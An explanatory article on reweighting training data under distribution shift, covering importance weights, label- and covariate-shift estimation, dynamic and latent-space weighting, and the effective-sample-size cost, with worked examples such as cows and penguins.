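# Reweighting training data for prediction that holds up when the distribution changes, and the limits of the method

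## Changing distributions and the idea of weighting

Reweighting means training a predictive model so that some examples count more than others. Researchers use it when their training data differ from the data the model will be used on. A survey office that reached too few young people can count each young respondent several times, and someone building an image classifier with too few photographs of cows on snow can do the same with those photographs. The method dates back to the survey statistics of the 1940s and 1950s, and its arithmetic is short. How much it helps depends on what changes between the two sets of data. It also depends on the model, since very flexible models can end up ignoring the weights.

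### Training on one distribution, predicting on another

In supervised learning, a training set consists of pairs, each with an input x, such as the pixels of a photograph, and a label y, such as the name of the animal in it. The data-generating distribution determines how often each combination of input and label occurs. It depends on everything that shaped the collection, such as which animals people photograph, where the animals stand, and what cameras the photographers own. Let p(x, y) be the distribution that generated the training data and q(x, y) the target distribution, on which the predictor has to work.

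The usual way to train is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which picks, from a set of candidate predictors, the one with the smallest average loss on the training examples. The loss measures how bad a prediction is (for instance, 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one), and every example counts equally in the average. If there are many examples and the set of candidates is not too rich, this average is close to the expected loss under p, so a low training loss is good evidence of a low loss on new examples from p.

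A low average loss on the training data is much weaker evidence about q than about the distribution the data came from. ERM uses any relationship between input and label that lowers the average loss, whether or not the relationship holds anywhere else. A test set held back from the same collection will not expose the problem, because the relationship holds there too. Amos Storkey argues similarly, in the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009), that models with quite different structures can fit a static environment equally well, and that a good fit there does not show that a model will predict well after the environment changes. His examples are a camera company that wants to sell its pattern-recognition software for use on other cameras, and a consultancy that sells network-intrusion detection software developed on data from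 four years ago.

### What can change

Under covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs changes, but the distribution of the label given the input stays the same. Storkey's example is predicting a person's risk of lung cancer in five years' time from their recent smoking habits. A public smoking ban changes how many people smoke heavily but not the risk that goes with a given habit, so the right prediction for someone with that habit stays the same.

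Label shift is the reverse: the frequencies of the labels change, while the inputs that go with each label look as they always did. Storkey, who calls this prior probability shift, gives the example of a spam filter. Suppose a certain phrase is four times as common in spam as in legitimate mail. If 20% of all mail is spam, a message with that phrase has an even chance of being spam. If the share of spam rises to 50%, the same message is spam with probability 0.8. The filter's old answer is now wrong, although nobody has changed the way they write. (If the spammers also change their wording, the case is no longer pure label shift.)

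In group shift, also called subpopulation shift, the proportions of the groups change but the distribution within each group stays the same. For example, a school might buy a speech recognizer trained mostly on recordings of adults. The children at the school sound like the few children in the training data, but they make up a much larger share of the speakers. The closest category in Storkey's list is "source component shift", a change in the strength of the components that contribute to the data.

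The most important case for the later theory involves a nuisance, a variable whose relationship with the label changes from one distribution to another. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, use the example of telling cows from penguins. Cows usually appear on grass and penguins near snow, so the background predicts the animal, but that prediction can be wrong for a cow photographed in winter. A relationship like this, which holds in training but can fail at test time, is called a spurious correlation. In their film review example, a director's name correlates with praise only in the years when that director makes well-liked films. In their chest X-ray example, pneumonia correlates with traits of the image unrelated to the lungs, because hospitals differ in how they take X-rays and in how many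 of their patients have pneumonia. Datasets rarely record such traits, and neural networks learn them easily.

These categories overlap. If we sort the animal pictures into four groups (cows on grass, cows on snow, penguins on grass, penguins on snow), a change in the link between animal and background is also a group shift. It is generally not a covariate shift, though, because the probability of the label given the input changes. A blurred shape on grass is likely to be a cow under the training distribution, but less likely where the two animals have the same mix of backgrounds.

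### The importance-weighting identity

Fix any predictor, and write L(x, y) for its loss on one example. Its average loss under the target distribution is a sum over all possible examples (an integral, if the inputs are continuous). Multiplying and dividing each term by p(x, y) gives the identity on which the whole method rests:

average loss under the target = Σ q(x, y) · L(x, y)

= Σ p(x, y) · [q(x, y) / p(x, y)] · L(x, y) = weighted average loss under the training distribution

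The ratio in square brackets is the importance weight, w = q/p. An example that is three times as common under the target distribution as under the training distribution gets weight 3. The identity holds for every predictor and every loss function, so one can minimize the weighted average loss over the training set instead of the plain average. The weighted average equals the target loss in expectation, but with a finite sample it can be a noisy estimate.

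The ratio involves the joint distribution of inputs and labels under the target, and anyone who knew that would have little need for the training data. This is why *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting* (2024) ties the method's guarantees to an assumption about how the two distributions differ. Each kind of shift assumes that some part of the distribution stays fixed, and that part cancels from the ratio. Under covariate shift the weight reduces to q(x)/p(x). Feng and Tian (2024) point out in *Lecture 3* of a short course on transfer learning that estimating this weight takes only unlabelled inputs from the target, which are usually easier to get than labelled ones. Under label shift the weight is q(y)/p(y), the new frequency of the label divided by the old. Under group shift it is the group's new share divided by its old share.

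Weighting requires overlap, meaning that whatever can occur under the target distribution can also occur under the training distribution. Formally, p(x, y) must be above zero wherever q(x, y) is. If penguins on grass occur under the target distribution but never under the training distribution, computing their weight means dividing by zero, and the training set contains no such picture to weight. Feng and Tian describe the infinite ratio as "not fixable in general" and assume that the ratio is bounded. In practice, cases that are possible but very rare in training are almost as much of a problem. If penguins on grass make up one in 10,000 images under the training distribution and a quarter under the target, their weight is a finite 2,500, but a training set of 1,000 images will most likely contain none of them.

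### A worked example: cows and penguins

A training set of 1,000 images might contain 500 cows and 500 penguins, with 90% of each animal on its usual background (grass for cows, snow for penguins) and 10% on the other. In the target distribution, animal and background are independent, and each of the four combinations makes up a quarter of the data. Puli and colleagues use the term "nuisance-randomized distribution" for a distribution like this, in which the nuisance (here, the background) is independent of the label (the animal) and the rest of the data-generating process is unchanged.

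| Image | Number | Training share | Target share | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 450 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 250 |
| Cow on snow | 50 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 5 | 250 |
| Penguin on snow | 450 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 250 |
| Penguin on grass | 50 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 5 | 250 |

The 900 usual images get weight 0.25/0.45, or about 0.56, and the 100 unusual ones get 0.25/0.05 = 5. The weights still add up to 1,000, but the effective sample size (roughly, the number of equally weighted images that would give the same precision) is smaller.

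Suppose ERM must choose between two simple predictors. The background rule uses only the background, predicting "cow" for grass and "penguin" for snow. The shape rule uses only the animal's shape and is right 85% of the time in each of the four groups. On the unweighted images, the background rule is right 900 times out of 1,000, so its accuracy is 90% and ERM would choose it. With the weights, its 900 correct answers have a total weight of 500, and so do its 100 mistakes. Its accuracy therefore falls to 50%, no better than chance, while the shape rule's stays at 85%. Weighting the same images would thus change ERM's choice to the shape rule.

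### One known target, or a whole family

There are two reasons to want such weights. The first is to predict well on one particular target distribution about which something is known. For example, a hospital knows the ages of its patients, and a polling firm has census data. The identity then applies directly, and the best predictor is the one that performs best on that target, however it makes its predictions. If 90% of cows in the target distribution stand on grass, the background is useful evidence, and using the shape rule instead would lower accuracy by five percentage points with no benefit in return.

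In other cases nobody knows which distribution will come next, and the predictor has to work on every member of a family of distributions. Puli and colleagues define a family whose members share the label frequencies, p(y), and the way the label and nuisance z together produce the input, p(x | y, z). The members differ only in p(z | y), the frequency of each nuisance value for a given label. This frequency must be positive for every label and nuisance value, so the definition guarantees overlap. In the running example, the share of cows on grass and the share of penguins on snow determine a member of the family.

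Puli and colleagues show that the best predictor for one member can do worse on another than a predictor that ignores the input. For example, if the frequency of the usual background drops from 90% to 10% for both animals, the background rule's accuracy also drops from 90% to 10%, well below the 50% achieved by blind guessing. The shape rule is 85% accurate on every member.

Invariant prediction here means predicting from features whose relationship with the label is the same in every distribution in the family. The animal's shape is such a feature if cows look like cows on any background, because the probability of "cow" given the shape is then the same whatever the mix of backgrounds. An invariant predictor may not be the best on any single distribution, and in the example it is not the best on the training distribution, but it still works when the mix of backgrounds changes.

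The importance-weighting identity alone does not guarantee this. It equates the weighted training loss with the loss on one target distribution, and a low loss on that target proves little about the loss on another. To use weighting for a whole family of distributions, one has to choose a target without the unstable relationship, such as the 25% table above, and then show separately that a predictor fitted to it also performs well on the rest of the family. One also has to know what the nuisance is. As Puli and colleagues note, one cannot learn this from a single training distribution, because the relationship between label and input is fixed within it. Someone has to have seen the relationship vary or have another reason to expect it to.

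### From survey sampling to machine learning

The idea of the weights comes from survey sampling, where unequal representation is often deliberate. Business surveys commonly sample large firms at a higher rate than small ones. Hansen and Hurwitz (1943) showed how to correct for this when the same unit can enter the sample more than once, and Horvitz and Thompson (1952) gave a general technique for samples drawn without replacement. They weighted each unit by the inverse of its probability of inclusion. *Survey Sampling During the Last 50 Years* (De Waal and Scholtus, 2023) remarks that this may look surprisingly simple in hindsight. The weights make an unbiased estimate possible even when the probabilities are unequal, provided that the statistician knows them and none of them is zero.

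Montaquila and Kalton derive the weight in *Sampling from Finite Populations*. Suppose unit i enters the sample with probability π, and counts with weight w if it enters and 0 if it does not. The estimate of the population total is unbiased if each unit counts once on average, that is, if π · w = 1, so w = 1/π. A person with a 1 in 200 chance of selection therefore gets weight 200. Strief and Meeden, in *Weights and Horvitz-Thompson*, write that survey statisticians encourage one another to read this weight as the number of people in the population whom the respondent represents. The derivation requires π to be above zero, which is the original form of the overlap condition.

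The inverse inclusion probability equals the importance weight up to a constant factor. If the population has density q(x) and a unit with characteristics x enters the sample with probability π(x), then the sample has density proportional to q(x) · π(x). The ratio of the population density to the sample density is therefore proportional to 1/π(x).

Hidetoshi Shimodaira applied the idea to predictive models in 2000, in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. The log-likelihood measures how probable a model makes the observed data, and maximizing it is ERM with a particular loss. Shimodaira weighted each observation's contribution to the log-likelihood. He showed that when the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces the true relationship, the best weight in large samples is the density of the inputs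 in the population divided by their density in the observations. He also noted that survey statisticians already used this method under the name pseudo-maximum likelihood.

A survey designer sets the inclusion probabilities and therefore knows them, but hardly any machine learning training set is sampled this way. Most resemble what de Waal and Scholtus call a nonprobability sample, such as an opt-in online survey, in which a unit's chance of being included is usually unknown. The weights then have to be estimated from data.

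## How the weights are estimated

Under covariate shift, the usual estimators use the training inputs and unlabelled target inputs to estimate the ratio q(x)/p(x) directly. They don't estimate the two densities separately and divide, because where p(x) is small, a slight error in its estimate changes the ratio a great deal. For example, if the true value of p(x) is 0.002 and the estimate is 0.001, the weight doubles.

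### A classifier for where an input came from

The simplest way to get the ratio is to turn the problem into classification. Pool the training inputs and the target inputs, ignore the original labels, and train a classifier to predict which of the two samples an input came from. Let s(x) be its estimated probability that x came from the target sample, and let n_p and n_q be the numbers of training and target inputs. By Bayes' rule, the odds s/(1 − s) equal n_q · q(x) divided by n_p · p(x), so

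w(x) = (n_p / n_q) · s(x) / (1 − s(x))

When the training and target samples are the same size, an input with s = 0.75 gets weight 3. With 10,000 training inputs and 1,000 target inputs, it gets weight 30, because target inputs were ten times rarer in the pool. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (Jiao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses this method with equal-sized samples and logistic loss, so the classifier's raw score estimates log w.

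The formula requires accurate probabilities, and a classifier that assigns most points to the right sample can still give inaccurate ones. When the two samples are the same size, raising s from 0.98 to 0.99 raises the weight from 49 to 99. The largest weights are therefore the most sensitive to small errors in s.

### Kernel mean matching and direct ratio fitting

Kernel mean matching solves for the weights themselves, one number per training input, without modelling w as a function. The weighted training sample should have the same averages as the target sample. Suppose the training sample is two people aged 20 and 60, and the mean age in the target sample is 50. Weights of 0.5 and 1.5 bring the weighted mean to 50. Matching one mean leaves other differences in place, so the method matches the means of a very large set of features at once, using a kernel, which is a function that measures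 how similar two inputs are. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerated Dynamic Importance Weighting with Versatile Divergence-Minimizing Estimators*, write the problem as minimizing

wᵀKw − 2kᵀw

over weights that are non-negative and average to roughly 1. The matrix K holds the similarity of each pair of training inputs. The entry of k for a training input is its total similarity to the target inputs, multiplied by n_p/n_q. The term with k therefore raises the weight of training inputs that resemble the target sample, while the term with K stops a cluster of near-identical training inputs from each taking the full weight due to the whole cluster. This is a quadratic program, a standard type of optimization problem. Its solution covers only the training inputs that went in, so a new input has no weight until someone solves the problem again.

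Direct ratio fitting returns a function instead. It models the weight as g(x), a sum of Gaussian bumps centred on target inputs, and solves for the non-negative heights of the bumps. The least-squares version minimizes the average squared difference between g and the true weight w over the training distribution. Since w is unknown, this looks impossible, but only the cross term, the training average of w · g, involves both functions, and by the importance-weighting identity it equals the target average of g. Apart from a constant, what remains is

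½ · (average of g² over the training inputs) − (average of g over the target inputs)

and both averages are easy to compute. In practice one adds a penalty on the heights to limit overfitting.

The other version minimizes how far the reweighted training distribution is from the target distribution, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The unknown part is again a constant and drops out. The remaining task is to maximize the average of log g over the target inputs, subject to g averaging 1 over the training inputs. Without that constraint, making g larger everywhere would always improve the objective.

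### Label shift: reading the weights off a classifier's mistakes

The weights are much easier to estimate under label shift, because there is only one per class, but the target labels are unknown. A classifier's predictions on the target inputs are not a substitute, because the share of inputs it assigns to each class includes its mistakes. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, showed how to correct for these mistakes. Their method needs a trained classifier, held-out labelled data from the training distribution, and unlabelled inputs from the target.

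Li, Han and Ma (2026), in *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints*, set out the derivation. Let C(i, j) be the share of held-out training examples for which the classifier predicts class i and the true class is j. These numbers form the confusion matrix. Under label shift, the inputs within a class look the same in both distributions, so the classifier predicts i for a member of class j equally often in both. The only thing that changes is how many members class j has, and that number changes by the factor w(j). The share of target inputs with prediction i is therefore

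C(i, 1) · w(1) + C(i, 2) · w(2) + … + C(i, K) · w(K)

There is one such equation for each of the K classes, and K unknown weights.

Take a classifier that is right on 90% of class 0 and 80% of class 1, in training data with equal numbers of each. The four entries of its confusion matrix are 0.45 (class 0, correct), 0.05 (class 0, predicted as 1), 0.10 (class 1, predicted as 0) and 0.40 (class 1, correct). Suppose it predicts class 0 for 27% of the target inputs. The equations are

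0.45 · w₀ + 0.10 · w₁ = 0.27

0.05 · w₀ + 0.40 · w₁ = 0.73

Multiplying the upper equation by 4 and subtracting the lower one leaves 1.75 · w₀ = 0.35, so w₀ = 0.2 and w₁ = 1.8. Class 0 made up half of the training data, so it makes up 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% of the target. Simply counting the class 0 predictions would have given 27%. Two thirds of those predictions are for examples from class 1, which is now so common that its 20% error rate produces more class 0 predictions than class 0 itself does.

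The target shares can also be solved for directly, using error rates within each true class, as in *Graph-Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (2025). If t is the target share of class 0, then 0.9t + 0.2(1 − t) = 0.27, so t = 0.07/0.7 = 0.1. The divisor 0.7 is the difference between how often the classifier predicts class 0 for true members and for non-members. The method requires this difference not to be zero. If it is zero, the predictions carry no information about the label and the equations have no unique solution. Otherwise, Lipton and colleagues allow the classifier to be biased, inaccurate or uncalibrated, although a better one gives tighter estimates.

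A more accurate classifier gives a tighter estimate. With 1,000 target inputs, the 27% has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, and dividing by 0.7 gives a standard error of 2 points on the estimated share of class 0. If the classifier is right only 55% of the time on each class, the divisor is 0.1 and the standard error rises to about 16 points, which makes the estimate nearly useless. Noise can even make an estimated weight negative.

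*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) describes two alternatives. One adds a penalty that pulls the weights towards 1, the value they would have without shift. The other is a maximum-likelihood method, which treats the classifier's probabilities as correct and finds the class frequencies that make the target data most likely. It therefore depends on how accurate those probabilities are, whereas the confusion-matrix method needs only the predicted classes.

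### Confidence regions for the label-shift weights

Li and colleagues compute the region of weights consistent with the data, rather than treating the estimated weights as exact, as is commonly done. They put a confidence interval around every entry of the confusion matrix and every predicted share, using standard intervals for proportions. Non-negative weights belong to the region if they meet two conditions in every equation. With the matrix entries at their upper limits, the left side must be at least the lower limit of the predicted share. With the entries at their lower limits, it must be at most the share's upper limit. These conditions are linear inequalities, so linear programming finds the smallest and largest possible value of each weight. The region's coverage guarantee holds for any sample size, provided that label shift holds exactly.

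If each of the six numbers in the example's two equations could be off by 0.01, solving the inequalities gives a w₀ from 0.11 to 0.29 and a w₁ from 1.71 to 1.89. The share of class 0 in the target then lies between about 6% and 14%. Errors of one percentage point in the six numbers can therefore leave w₀ uncertain by a factor of two and a half.

An earlier method solved the equations by Gaussian elimination on the intervals, which adds unnecessary width at every step. Li and colleagues prove that their intervals are never wider than those from the earlier method, and on synthetic data with 200 or more classes the older intervals were typically almost 2,000 times as long. They also tested the weights in conformal prediction, which outputs a set of labels meant to contain the right one with a chosen probability, here 90%. On a news dataset with simulated label shift, sets built from a single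 estimate of the weights contained the right label less than 90% of the time when the shift was extreme, while those built from the confidence region stayed above 90%.

In a test on real driving images, with Singapore as the training distribution and Boston as the target, even the weights computed from the actual label frequencies gave less than 90% coverage. The label shift assumption probably does not hold between the two cities, because their street scenes differ in more than the number of cars and pedestrians. The confidence regions still reached 90% coverage, but only because they were wide enough to offset some of the error from the violated assumption. This protection shrinks as more data narrow the regions, which account for sampling error but not for a wrong assumption about the shift.

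### Why ratio estimation breaks down on images

The label-shift method reduces each image to a single predicted class before estimating anything, a simplification that isn't available under covariate shift. According to *Multiply Robust Estimation for Local Distribution Shifts with Multiple Domains* (2024), the error of label-shift weights shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, while learning covariate-shift weights without assuming a simple form for them is statistically hard in general.

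The error bounds of Jiao and colleagues show that the weights get harder to estimate as the number of input dimensions grows. The part of the bound due to weight estimation shrinks like m^(−β/(2β + p)), where m is the sample size, p is the number of input dimensions and β measures how smooth the log of the ratio is. For β = 2 and two dimensions, the exponent is −1/3, so eight times the data halves this part of the bound. For a hundred dimensions, the exponent is −1/52, and halving it takes 2⁵² times the data, or about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ times. Even a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 dimensions. These are upper bounds and ignore logarithmic factors, so a particular problem may be easier.

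The ratio is hard to estimate partly because it has to account for every change in the inputs, including changes unrelated to the label. If the target photographs come from a camera with slightly different sensor noise, a flexible classifier can distinguish almost all of them from the training photographs. Its probabilities then approach 0 and 1, and the weights become tiny or enormous, even though the animals look the same.

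### The circular dependency and dynamic importance weighting

One remedy is to estimate the ratio on a few informative features, such as those from the hidden layers of a trained image classifier, instead of on raw pixels. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Deep Learning under Distribution Shift*, point out that this is circular, because good weights require features from a good classifier, but training a classifier that is good on the target requires the weights. A classifier trained without weights is biased towards the training distribution, and so are its features.

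They compare two ways out. Static weighting accepts the bias: train a classifier without weights, estimate the weights once on its features, then train again with those weights. Dynamic importance weighting alternates between the two tasks throughout training. It requires a small labelled sample from the target, and it starts with all weights equal to 1. In the version they recommend, each training step then goes as follows:

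1. Draw a small batch of training examples and a small batch of target examples, and run both through the current network.
2. Compute the network's loss on every example in both batches.
3. Use kernel mean matching to find weights for the training examples such that their weighted losses match the losses on the target examples.
4. Hold these weights fixed, compute the weighted average loss on the training batch, and update the network.

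The matching in step 3 represents each example by a single number, its loss, which avoids the problem of dimension. However, the resulting weights may not equal the true ratio. Fang and colleagues prove that a fixed, deterministic and invertible transformation preserves the ratio, but the loss is not invertible because an image cannot be recovered from it. They require only that the weights make the training loss match the target loss for the current network, and they estimate new weights at the next step. A second version matches hidden-layer features separately within each class. It comes closer to meeting the theorem's conditions, but it failed to scale to 100 classes because a batch contains too few examples of each.

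Most of the experiments use label noise, where some training labels are wrong but the inputs are unchanged. Importance weights apply because a picture of a cat labelled "dog" occurs in training but hardly ever in the target, so its correct weight is close to zero. The target sample was 1,000 correctly labelled images. The table gives percentage accuracy on Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing) and on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes). A wrong label can be any other class in symmetric noise, and is always the same neighbouring class in pair noise.

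| Dataset and share of wrong labels | Kernel mean matching on raw inputs | Static weights (from losses) | Dynamic weights (from losses) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, 40% symmetric | 80.5 | 88.7 | 88.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 30% pair | 45.0 | 80.5 | 84.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% symmetric | 44.3 | 76.4 | 80.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 50% symmetric | 42.8 | 71.5 | 76.3 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% symmetric | 10.6 | 47.4 | 53.7 |

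The theory of high-dimensional ratios predicts the collapse on raw photographs. Most of the recovery comes from estimating the weights from each image's loss instead of the image itself, which static weighting already does. Alternating adds another four to six points on the photographs and nothing on the clothing pictures, so the circular dependency causes some of the damage, but not most of it.

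Dynamic weighting improved accuracy only slightly under label shift. When the common classes in Fashion-MNIST had 100 times as many examples as the rare ones, it reached 84.0%, against 83.5% without weights, a difference well within the variation between runs. At a ratio of 200, it reached 81.4% against 79.1%. Its estimated weights were much closer to the true weights than those from kernel matching on raw inputs (a mean error of 0.45 instead of 1.10 at a ratio of 100). But training with the true weights at that ratio gave only 83.3%, no better than training without weights, so estimation errors cannot fully explain the small gains.

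Dynamic weighting is also slow, because it solves a quadratic program to convergence for every batch. The accelerated version by Fang and colleagues (2026) takes only one or a few gradient steps on the weights per batch, starting from each example's previous weight, since the network's next update makes the solution obsolete anyway. The same scheme works with least-squares and Kullback-Leibler fitting as well as kernel matching. On ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, the original method was too slow to finish, and the accelerated version cut the training time per pass by more than 95%.

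The Kullback-Leibler variant reached 65.9% accuracy on ImageNet with 40% of the labels wrong and 20,000 correctly labelled images as the target sample, against 57.7% without weights. It also needed far less target data than the original method. On CIFAR-10 with 40% noise, cutting the target sample from 1,000 images to 10 lowered its accuracy only from 87.1% to 86.1%, while the original method's fell from 85.4% to 61.0%. Under label shift, acceleration saved time and left accuracy about the same.

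Both papers used artificial shifts, made by corrupting labels or removing examples from some classes. Label noise suits a method based on losses, because a mislabelled image tends to have a high loss, which makes it easier to identify. A photograph of a cow in an unfamiliar place may also have a high loss, but its weight should be raised. These experiments do not establish whether losses alone can distinguish the two cases.

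### Weighting in a learned latent space

Jiao and colleagues return to covariate shift with only unlabelled target inputs. They estimate the ratio on learned features and train in three separate stages. First, they train a representation R(x), a short list of features, on labelled training data. They then train a classifier to distinguish training inputs from target inputs using R(x), and convert its output into weights. Finally, they keep the representation and weights fixed and fit the predictor by weighted ERM on fresh training examples.

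Unlike the theorem on invertible transformations, their analysis allows R to discard information under certain conditions. The central condition is sufficiency, which means that once R(x) is known, the rest of the input provides no further information about the label. The distribution of the label given R(x) must also be the same in the training and target data, which follows from sufficiency if the original inputs satisfy covariate shift. Finally, the overlap condition must hold for R(x).

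Under these conditions, the weight for a value of R is the average of the original weights over all training inputs with that value. Suppose lung cancer risk depends only on smoking, and the target population also has more blue-eyed people. Among people who smoke equally, the original ratio gives blue-eyed people a higher weight, say 1.5, and everyone else 0.5. If half of them in the training data have blue eyes, the latent ratio gives all of them a weight of 1, and the target loss is the same because eye colour affects neither the prediction nor the risk. The error bound now depends on the dimension of R instead of the dimension of the input. The weights also vary less, which helps even when the ratio is known exactly.

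If R drops something that matters, the argument fails. Suppose risk depends on both smoking and age, R keeps only smoking, and the target population is older. Then the risk for a given smoking habit differs between the two populations, and no weight that depends on smoking alone can correct for it. Sufficiency is also hard to verify, because R comes from training labels and a feature that hardly varied in training may matter in the target.

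In experiments on six small datasets, latent weighting had the highest average accuracy of four variants. On Office-Caltech, a set of object photographs from four sources, it scored 68.9%. The same kind of representation without weights scored 66.7%, and weighting and predicting from raw images scored 37.0%. Learning features accounted for nearly all of the improvement on photographs, and weighting added about two points. These runs used flattened weights (the estimated ratio raised to a power of at most 1, to reduce variance), which the theory does not cover.

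All of those networks learned from scratch. When Jiao and colleagues started from a network already trained on ImageNet, their method did worse than ERM on three of the four photograph sources, scoring 85.9% against ERM's 95.8% on images from Amazon, for instance. It did better only on the fourth, with 100% against 91.5%. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that the photograph sources may not satisfy covariate shift. They did not measure how far the learned features were from sufficient or how accurate the estimated ratios were.

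## When weighting helps, and what it costs in samples

Weighting helps if the model would otherwise learn the wrong relationship for the target distribution. But it also reduces precision, because a few heavily weighted examples can dominate the average, so it can make a predictor worse even when the weights are exactly right.

### Correct and incorrect models

A model class, such as all straight lines, is well specified, or correct, if it contains the true distribution of the label given the input, and misspecified if it does not. In *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, Shimodaira showed that in large samples the density ratio is the best weight for a misspecified class, while equal weights, which give ordinary maximum likelihood, are best for a correct one. At moderate sample sizes, the best choice lies somewhere between equal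 weights and the density ratio.

Feng and Tian give a short argument for the correctly specified case. At any single input, the true label distribution has the lowest expected log loss. If the model class contains the truth, one parameter setting therefore minimizes the expected loss at every input, and so minimizes the average under any weighting. Weighted and unweighted training approach the same answer as the sample grows, and the weights only add noise in finite samples. If the class is misspecified, no setting is best at every input. A better fit at some inputs means a worse fit at others, and the weights determine which inputs matter more.

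Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, illustrate the misspecified case by fitting a straight line to the curve sin(πx)/(πx), which falls from 1 at x = 0 to about −0.2 near x = 1.5 and then rises again. The 150 training inputs cluster around x = 1, where the curve is falling, and the target inputs cluster around x = 2, where it is rising. The best line for the training distribution slopes downwards and predicts about −0.5 at x = 2, where the true value is 0. The best line for the target distribution slopes upwards. More training data would not help the unweighted fit, because it would approach the downward-sloping line. If the model could represent the curve, the fits for both distributions would approach the curve.

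Shimodaira's result for correct models concerns very large samples and compares only different ways of weighting. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, extend it to finite samples and to all possible methods. Their measure is the excess risk, the target loss beyond that of the true parameters. Above a certain sample size n, the excess risk of unweighted maximum likelihood is at most a constant times

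Tr(I_T · I_S⁻¹) / n

apart from a logarithmic factor. I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices of the training and target distributions, which measure how sharply the expected loss rises as the parameters move away from their true values. The inverse of I_S describes how uncertain the parameter estimates are, and I_T describes how much an error in each parameter matters on the target. Ge and colleagues also prove that no method, including any that uses target inputs, can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor in the worst case. The density ratio does not even have to be bounded.

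Ge and colleagues suggest that their result is increasingly relevant because large modern models can represent almost any relationship. However, their proofs assume that the training loss has a single minimum (or, in one extension, two equivalent ones) and that the Fisher information is invertible. A neural network with more parameters than training examples usually meets neither condition. The importance weights may also have no effect on such a network.

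The argument also depends on covariate shift. The example of cows and penguins does not meet that condition, so a model that is exactly right about the training distribution is wrong about the target, and making the model more flexible does not remove the need for weights. If shape and background are independent within each animal, a picture with a cow's shape on snow shows a penguin with probability 0.61 in the training data, where shape is 85% reliable and background 90%. In the target distribution, where the background carries no information, the same picture shows a cow with probability 0.85.

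### Variance and the effective sample size

For n independent training examples, the weighted average loss of a fixed predictor has variance

(1/n) · [average of w² · L² under p − (target loss)²]

If the loss lies between 0 and 1, the average in the brackets is at most the mean squared weight, the average of w² under the training distribution. Substituting w = q/p gives

average of w² = Σ p · (q/p)² = Σ q²/p = 1 + Σ (q − p)²/p

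The last sum is the chi-squared divergence, which measures how far apart the two distributions are. It is zero when they are identical. Since the weights average 1, the sum is also the variance of the weights.

The effective sample size expresses this cost as a number of examples:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The effective sample size is n when all the weights are equal. In large samples it is close to n divided by the mean of the squared weights. Of the 1,000 animal pictures, the 900 usual ones have a weight of 0.556 and the other 100 have a weight of 5. The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to 278 + 2,500 = 2,778, so the effective sample size is 1,000²/2,778 = 360. For the shape rule, which has an accuracy of 85%, the standard error of the estimated accuracy rises from 1.1 percentage points to 1.9.

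A general rule follows from the same calculation. Let ρ be the share of pictures with the usual background. Giving both kinds of picture half of the total weight takes weights of 0.5/ρ and 0.5/(1 − ρ), so the mean squared weight is

ρ · (0.5/ρ)² + (1 − ρ) · (0.5/(1 − ρ))² = 0.25/ρ + 0.25/(1 − ρ) = 1 / [4ρ(1 − ρ)]

and the effective sample size is 4ρ(1 − ρ) times n. That is 36% of the sample at ρ = 0.9, 4% at 0.99 and 0.4% at 0.999. When ρ is close to 1, the effective sample size is roughly four times the number of unusual pictures, however many usual ones the training set contains.

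The formula can overstate the effective sample size when the sample contains no rare examples. At ρ = 0.999, a sample of 1,000 pictures has a 37% chance of containing no unusual backgrounds. Every picture then has the same weight, so the formula gives an effective sample size of 1,000, although the sample contains no information about half of the target distribution.

### How the cost grows with dimension

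Small shifts in many features add up to a large mean squared weight. Suppose each of d independent features has a normal distribution with variance 1, and its mean is 0 in training and 0.5 in the target. Any one feature barely separates the two distributions. The best guess based on it, about which sample an input came from, is right only 60% of the time. The weight for one feature is exp(0.5x − 0.125), and its mean square under the training distribution is exp(0.25), or 1.28. Because the features are independent, the mean squares multiply:

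average of w² = exp(0.25d)

This factor is about 12 at d = 10, 148 at d = 20 and 22,000 at d = 40. At d = 20, a training set of 10,000 examples has an effective sample size of about 67.

The same shift does little harm to a correct model fitted without weights. Ge and colleagues work out their bound for linear regression with normal inputs like these and get a trace of ‖α‖² + σ²d, where α is the shift in the means and σ is the target's standard deviation. Here the trace is 0.25d + d, which is 25 at d = 20, compared with 20 if there were no shift, so unweighted regression needs about 25% more data to be equally accurate on the target. Putting the true weights into the large-sample formula for weighted maximum likelihood gives about 3,340 instead of 25, so weighting a correct linear model would take more than 130 times as much data to reach the same accuracy.

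### A learning bound for weighted training

The variance formula applies to one fixed predictor, whereas training compares many predictors and picks the one that looks best. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, give a bound that holds for all of them at once. Suppose the set of candidates is finite, with N members, the loss lies between 0 and 1, and no weight exceeds M. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate satisfies

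target loss ≤ weighted training loss + 2M · k/(3n) + √(2 · (average of w²) · k/n)

where k = log N + log(1/δ). In large samples the square root is the dominant term. Since n divided by the average of w² is roughly the effective sample size, that term is what one would get from an unweighted sample of that smaller size. The largest weight appears only in the term that shrinks faster.

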